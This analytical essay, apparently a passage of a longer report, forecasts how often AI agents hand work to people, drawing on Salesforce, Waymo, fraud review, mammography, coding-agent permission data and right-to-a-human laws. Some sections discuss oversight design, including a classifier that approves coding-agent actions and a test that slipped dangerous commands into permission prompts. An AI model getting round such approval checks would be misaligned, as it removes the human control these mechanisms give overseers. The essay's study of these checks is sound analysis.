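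### From 84% to 63%

Salesforce's reported resolution rate then dropped sharply. The April 2026 row comes from Engage Evolution's *Agentforce’s 2.6M Support Chats at 63% Resolution Set the Benchmark* (2026), a marketing blog post that cites a Salesforce announcement, and the June row comes directly from Salesforce.

| Date | Total so far | Resolved | Handed to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
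| Spring 2025 | 500,000 conversations | 84% | 4% |
| July 2025 | 1 million conversations | 84% | About 5% |
| April 2026 | 2.6 million conversations | 63% | – |
| June 2026 | 4.3 million inquiries | 70% | – |

If the 63% is an average over all 2.6 million conversations, and 84% was right for the first million, Agentforce resolved only about 50% of the next 1.6 million. The agent itself is unlikely to have become that much worse while the models behind such products were improving, so either the definition of "resolved" or the mix of questions probably changed. Salesforce doesn't appear to have explained the drop.

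Salesforce may have adopted a stricter definition of a resolved chat. By July 2025, it was asking customers at the end of each chat whether Agentforce had solved their problem. A rate based on those answers would be lower than one that counts silence as success. Salesforce now also sells an agent that it bills only per resolution, with no charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy, so it has had to decide which chats it can fairly bill as resolved.

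Salesforce reported that Agentforce resolved 86% of its first 12,000 conversations in Japanese, but a later version of the same page gives 77% after more than 50,000. If both figures are running averages, the rate for the later conversations was about 74%. Later users may have asked harder questions, although a new definition of a resolved conversation could also have lowered the rate.

The rise to 70% in June is also hard to interpret. Between late April and late June, the total grew by 1.7 million, or more than 200,000 a week, whereas Agentforce had been handling about 45,000 conversations a week in 2025. Salesforce was probably counting different things, perhaps because the larger total includes the telephone line that Fisher mentions. The four rows can't establish a trend in either direction.

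Salesforce has a commercial interest in all these numbers because it sells Agentforce and has agreed to buy Fin. I would trust the unflattering reports most, since a company has little reason to invent a story about trapped customers or to publish 63% after advertising 84%.

Staff numbers are a poor guide to the deferral rate. HR Dive reports that Salesforce cut its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, a fall of 44%, whereas VentureBeat had reported a 5% fall in cases. The two figures may cover different periods, and Salesforce moved some engineers to other jobs.

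### Waymo's remote assistants

Staffing is almost the only figure available for robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars can contact a remote assistant for help with a confusing situation, such as a blocked road. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

This ratio does rule out constant supervision, so Waymo can't be running its service by having these assistants secretly drive the cars. If each assistant dealt with one car at a time, they could attend to at most 2.3% of the fleet at any moment, an average of 84 seconds per car per hour.

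The ratio is much less informative about how often the cars ask for help, because any estimate of that also depends on how long each request takes and how busy the assistants are. The table gives three invented examples for a fleet with every car on the road.

| Time per request | Share of time assistants are busy | Requests answered per hour | Average gap between answered requests, per car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
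| 1 minute | 50% | 2,100 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 1,050 | 2.9 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 210 | 14 hours |

The same 70 people could be answering ten times as many requests in the first case as in the last. It is quite possible that they are busy for only a small share of their time, because a car stuck in traffic needs a quick answer and Waymo must keep spare staff for busy periods. If some of the 3,000 cars were parked or charging, the cars on the road would be sending requests at a higher rate than the table suggests.

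Waymo also claims that most requests resolve before anyone answers. If so, 2,100 answered requests an hour would mean more than 4,200 in total. Presumably a car often asks as a precaution and then finds that the obstacle has moved. In these cases the car escalates but no person decides anything, much as a payment can expire in Adyen's review queue. A company could therefore report a high escalation rate or a low rate of human help from the same logs, and both would be accurate.

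A change in the ratio would also be ambiguous. If Waymo doubled its fleet and kept 70 assistants on duty, each car might be requesting help half as often, or the assistants might be answering faster or spending less time idle. Distinguishing these explanations would require a count of requests.

Senator Edward Markey asked robotaxi operators how often their cars request help, and they refused to say. A very low rate would be good advertising, so the refusals are weak evidence that the rates are higher than that. The companies may also want to keep the information from competitors. They could publish the rates of answered and unanswered requests per thousand miles without revealing where or why their cars get stuck.

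## A forecast of agent escalation rates

Robotaxi companies won't say how often their cars ask for help, so a forecast for AI agents has to rely on older systems with longer records. The table compares four of them with what the theory predicts for each explanation. The binding cause is the one whose removal would lower the deferral rate most. The percentage after it is a judgement of how likely that diagnosis is to be right.

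| Domain | Label noise | Missing information | Distribution shift | Business threshold | Binding cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud (online orders) | Too rare to fill the queue | UK shops gained bank checks, and review didn't fall | Attacks rose in the pandemic while review fell | Trade-association members review 3% of orders, other large merchants 26% | Business threshold, mostly staffing and habit (75%) |
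| Identity (E-Verify) | Little sign of it | New records more than halved wrongful mismatches among foreign-born citizens | New marriages and visas replace the cases that officials resolve | Managers lowered a match threshold to reduce manual work | Missing information, for workers wrongly flagged (85%) |
| Medicine (European breast screening) | Radiologists take under 4% of scans to a consensus meeting | Explains many missed cancers but few deferrals | New sites may need a new cut-off | Rules put a radiologist on every scan | Business threshold, through law and protocol (95%) |
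| Moderation (Facebook in the EU) | Reviewers often disagree, but one more reviewer can't settle that | People handle more of the bullying, where context matters | Little measured evidence | A policy change raised people's share of violence removals from 25% to 89% | Business threshold (65%) |

Confidence is lowest for moderation because the platforms don't report the share of posts that people review. The medical row would differ for British chest X-rays, where the AI's own errors account for much of the deferral rate, so a better model should lower it.

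In three of the four domains, a better model wouldn't lower the rate much by itself. Agents won't necessarily plateau for the same reason, because a business threshold lasts only until someone changes it, and it may date from when the software was much worse. A shop that began reviewing every order above €1,000 ten years ago may never have reconsidered that limit. Thresholds like this tend to change suddenly, when someone decides to trust the system, and with coding agents these changes have come quickly. OpenAI cut permission requests to people about 200-fold by letting a second agent answer them.

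### What an agent can settle without a person

An agent handling the €1,200 camera order can email the customer. If the customer replies that the camera is a birthday present for a sister, nobody at the shop has to phone them.

Anthropic's list of the reasons Claude Code stops suggests that roughly 44% of the stops would disappear, without any improvement in the model that does the work, if Claude Code had access to the test results and credentials it asks for and a second agent gave all the approvals. Most of the rest involve vague requests or choices between approaches. A stronger model could guess what the user wants in some of these cases, but sometimes the user hasn't decided yet.

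Authority is different, because somebody who holds it has to grant it to the agent, usually in advance and with a limit. Suppose 70% of the camera shop's refund claims are for less than €50, 25% are for €50 to €500, and 5% are for more. If the manager lets the agent pay up to €50, people approve 30% of refunds. If the limit is €500, people approve 5%, even though the agent is the same. The manager will presumably look at the agent's record before raising the limit, so better models lower the rate indirectly and after a delay.

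Developers deliberately keep some limits on agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions that users once had to approve. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Why harder work can hide progress

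People also give agents harder work as the agents improve. If an agent escalates with probability q at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it escalates at least once in the task is

1 − (1 − q)^n

An agent that escalates on 1% of steps has an 18% chance of escalating at least once in a 20-step task. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.1% and users respond by giving it 200-step tasks, the chance is 18% again.

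| Escalation rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A company that tracked only the rate per task would see a plateau while its agent became a hundred times more reliable per step. The employees who answer the agent's questions would notice a big difference, because the same amount of work would cause a tenth of the interruptions. Ten 20-step tasks at the old rate produce two questions on average, while one 200-step task at the new rate produces 0.2.

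Assuming independence probably overstates the share of tasks with an escalation, because escalations cluster. A single vague request can lead to several questions. If an agent averages 0.2 questions per task but asks four in every task where it asks any, only 5% of tasks involve a question.

In OpenAI's internal figures, users originally had to approve 7.2% of actions, which by the formula gives a task of 20 actions a 78% chance of at least one permission request. With the second agent, only 0.03% of actions reach the user, so the chance is 6% for a task of 200 actions and 45% for one of 2,000. Permission requests could therefore become common again on very long tasks, even after a 200-fold reduction in the rate per action.

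It isn't clear how fast tasks are getting longer. The share of Codex users who set day-long tasks rose sharply in early 2026, but Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, even as the longest turns grew. New users kept arriving, and they tend to give the agent less freedom. The growth in task length therefore seems to come from a minority of heavy users, and everyone else's tasks may be growing much less.

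### What the law requires

Laws that give people a right to a human differ a lot in how many cases they force a person to handle.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law allows it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result, which is an appeal rather than a deferral.

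The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has delayed the rules for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but kept the oversight duties. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly gave Brussels more time. The oversight rule requires that people be able to understand, overrule and stop the system, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. A lender could perhaps comply with a small team that monitors thousands of decisions, if regulators accept that as real oversight.

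Spain's customer-service law, Act 10/2025, covers providers of any size in utilities, transport, banking and other basic services, plus large companies that sell to consumers. According to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026), a customer who asks must get a person on the phone within three minutes in at least 95% of cases. A customer unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor. Clifford Chance gives the general deadline as 27 December 2026, and KPMG (2026) gives it as 28 December.

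California's AB 1609 applies from 1 January 2027 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer Californians a customer-service chatbot, according to Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026). When a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange a callback within one business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, states that chatbots are increasingly common and "everybody hates them".

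Ireland has a narrower rule. *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (Connaught Telegraph, July 2026) describes a new right to ask for a person when shopping over the phone. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* attributes the change to EU rules. If that is correct, other member states should have something similar.

| Rule | Applies from | What a person must do | Lowest deferral rate it allows |
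| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Review the decision if the individual asks | Near zero if an exception applies, otherwise 100% |
| AI Act, oversight of listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Watch the system and be able to overrule it | Near zero |
| Spain, Act 10/2025 | Late December 2026 | Take the call when a customer asks | The share of customers who ask |
| California, AB 1609 | 1 January 2027 | Talk to the customer, or call back | The share of customers who ask |
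| German breast screening | Already in force | Read every mammogram, twice | 100% |

Only the German rule sets a high escalation rate regardless of what anyone wants. The Spanish and Californian laws mostly constrain companies whose agents keep customers from reaching a person, as Salesforce's did when it handed over only 1% of conversations.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would ban online interfaces that manipulate or deceive consumers and would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A chatbot that hides how to reach a person might fall under that ban, but Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, traders in the EU are also fully responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers. This responsibility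 raises the cost of a mistake and therefore, by Chow's rule, the threshold.

### How many customers will ask?

The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 87% consider it essential for a company that uses generative AI in customer service to offer access to a person. Half said the technology made their interactions easier. People can want the option without using it, so the 87% is not an estimate of the deferral rate. Salesforce's experience is a better guide to that rate. When the company made engineers easier to reach, handoffs rose to only about 5%.

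*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot. Only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request, but 85% said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells such systems, commissioned the poll, and people are bad at predicting what they will accept. Still, the poll suggests that many customers who ask for a person mainly want their problem solved, and those requests should become less common as agents improve. Tangermann seems too pessimistic in thinking that a 90% success rate is a long way off, since Fin's best customers in each industry already report an average resolution rate of 85%, though Fin defines resolution generously.

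Customers' use of outside AI tools could raise the deferral rate. Gartner found that, in their latest service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to use a tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. They went to the company for transactions, account details or help with something complicated. Suppose a company gets 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones, and its agent hands staff 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Staff then handle 104 of the 1,000 cases, or 10%. If customers take half the easy questions to ChatGPT instead, the deferral rate rises to 15%, although staff handle slightly fewer cases (97 of 650).

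Customers' own agents could instead lower the escalation rate. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) forecasts that "machine customers", meaning AI agents acting for people, will start half of all service requests by 2030. An agent that checks on a parcel every hour would add many easy cases to the denominator without asking for a human.

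### Other forecasts of automation

Gartner (2025) also made the best-known forecast in customer service. In March 2025, it predicted that agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help by 2029 and cut operating costs by 30%. The 80% applies only to common issues. If those are 70% of a company's contacts and its agent resolves nothing else, the agent would resolve 56% of all contacts. The modest 30% saving suggests that Gartner expects the remaining cases to be expensive.

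That September, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is a very safe prediction, because it would hold even if every company deferred only one case in ten thousand to a human. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, expects AI to handle 80% of digital service interactions within five years, according to an advocacy group's campaign material cited in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)* (Neely, 2026). "Handle" could mean anything from greeting the customer to paying the refund.

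None of these forecasts has come due, so only smaller predictions can be checked so far. Intercom's early promise that Fin would resolve 50% of questions came true about a year late. Predictions about staffing have been less accurate. Most online merchants in the surveys of 2021 and 2022 planned to reduce or eliminate manual review, but the review rate hardly changed. Neely also describes how Commonwealth Bank in Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 in favour of an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted that it still needed the roles. Three cases are far too few for a track record, but they suggest that predictions about what agents can answer are more reliable than predictions about how many people a company will need.

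### The numbers

The figures below are judgements informed by the evidence on each kind of work. Each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, with 10% on either side, and the median is in brackets. The 2035 figures represent the longer run.

| Kind of work | Unit | End of 2028 | 2035 | Chance of under 1% in 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine customer queries | Share of the agent's conversations that an employee joins or takes over | 4–15% (8%) | 0.5–10% (3%) | 20% |
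| Account changes and refunds | Share of requests that an employee approves or takes over | 12–40% (22%) | 2–25% (9%) | 5% |
| Long coding tasks | Share of tasks worth over eight hours of human work in which the agent asks a person at least once before submitting | 20–65% (40%) | 5–60% (25%) | 3% |
| Regulated decisions about people | Share of EU decisions on credit, jobs and public benefits that a person makes or approves before they take effect | 40–85% (65%) | 15–80% (45%) | 2% |

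The forecast for routine queries starts from the 24% of questions that Fin left unresolved in mid-2026 and the 5% that Salesforce handed over in 2025. Fin's figure includes hard questions, so the rate for routine ones should already be well below 24%. The new laws in Spain and California will probably keep that rate from falling as fast as the agents improve.

The estimate for refunds is based on less evidence. When a support agent can only quote help articles, its escalation rate plateaus near 50%. Connecting it to the order system should prevent many of those escalations. After that, the rate depends mostly on the refund limits managers set.

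In the SWE-chat coding logs, Claude Code asks for clarification in about 3% of turns. If a day-long task contains as much work as 20 ordinary turns, the chance of at least one question is 46%, or 26% if the rate per turn halves. The median for 2028 is closer to 46% because "over eight hours" has no upper limit, and by then many of these tasks may contain weeks of work. For tasks of exactly eight hours, a better median would be 20%. Counting review of the finished code, which is a separate deferral, would raise the 2028 median to about 65%.

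The regulated row combines approvals and refusals, though human involvement differs greatly between them. Companies seem more willing to let software approve than refuse, as the fraud surveys suggested. By the end of 2028, people will probably make or sign off on around 80% of refusals in these fields but less than half of approvals. The row excludes medicine. There is an 85% chance that radiologists will still read at least 95% of mammograms in Europe's national screening programmes at the end of 2028, and about a 45% chance that they will in 2035.

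### The case for near zero

People may be poor reviewers of agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode.

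The gap is so large that its direction is hard to doubt, even though Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the experiment, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The gap matters because poor reviewers justify a lower confidence threshold for acting without asking. At the camera shop's costs, a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time lowers the threshold to 80%, so an agent that was at least 80% sure of everything would never ask.

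Companies can also remove most of the other obstacles. They can write down the answers to recurring questions, give agents access to more records and raise spending limits in advance. According to Anthropic, only 0.8% of actions on its API appear to be irreversible, so people can correct most mistakes afterwards. None of the laws on customer service requires a person to step in unless the customer asks. Agents' resolution rates have also risen much faster than anything in the fraud or screening data, so a forecast based on those older systems may underestimate the pace of change.

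This argument is strongest where the agent can find a right answer. It is why the forecast includes a 20% chance that fewer than 1% of routine queries will reach a person in 2035.

### The case for high rates that last

Only the user can supply some of the answers an agent needs. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, and a more intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily know which of two checkout pages a shop's owner will like. HiL-Bench showed that weaker agents often guess when they lack information, so a more intelligent agent may even ask more often.

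Even rare serious actions add up over long tasks. If companies required a person's approval for the 0.8% of actions that appear irreversible, and these were spread evenly, 15% of 20-step tasks and 80% of 200-step tasks would need at least one approval. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Agents that do well are also given new responsibilities. Once the camera shop's agent has handled small refunds for a year without trouble, the manager may let it negotiate with suppliers, where it starts with little authority and asks about almost everything. The overall escalation rate could therefore stay at 20% for a decade while the work being escalated changes each year. North American merchants reviewed 20% of orders in both 2009 and 2016, although fraud software presumably improved in between.

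However, companies can authorize a whole class of actions at once, and an agent with a good memory can learn its owner's preferences. Both should work well for refunds but less well for long coding projects, where the important choices are often new. The upper end of the 2035 range is therefore 60% for coding and 25% for refunds.

### What would move the forecast

Spain could soon supply the best evidence on customer queries. Under Act 10/2025, large companies must assess their customer service every year, have an auditor check the measurements and publish the results on their websites. They must have the documents ready for authorities by the end of the following March, so figures for 2027 should exist by spring 2028. If these show that fewer than 2% of customers ask for a person even when getting one takes three minutes, the median forecast for routine queries in 2028 should fall from 8%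 to about 4%. If large companies in California see handoffs rise above 15% after January 2027 and stay there for a year, it should rise to about 14%.

For refunds, the most useful figure would be the distribution of agents' spending limits. If a retailer let its agent pay claims of up to €500 and saw no increase in fraud over a year, that would be strong evidence for the lower half of the forecast range, especially if competitors did the same.

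Coding companies could test the effect of harder work by reporting escalation rates by task length. If the rate on eight-hour tasks halves every year while the rate over all long tasks stays flat, agents are improving but being given harder work. A flat rate among tasks of the same length would be more worrying. The share of plans that users reject is another good measure. If it fell from 39% to below 10%, agents would have learned to predict what people want, and the median forecast of 25% for 2035 would be much too high. If agents asked fewer questions but users rejected plans just as often, it would mean only that agents had started to guess.

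For regulated decisions, regulators' first rulings after 2 December 2027 matter more to this forecast than any benchmark. If regulators accept human oversight of a sample of decisions, the median for 2035 should drop to about 30%. If they or the courts require a person to examine each refusal, it should rise to about 65%. If a screening programme let AI clear low-risk mammograms alone and interval cancers had not increased after two years, the case for having a person review every decision would weaken, including in fields well beyond medicine.
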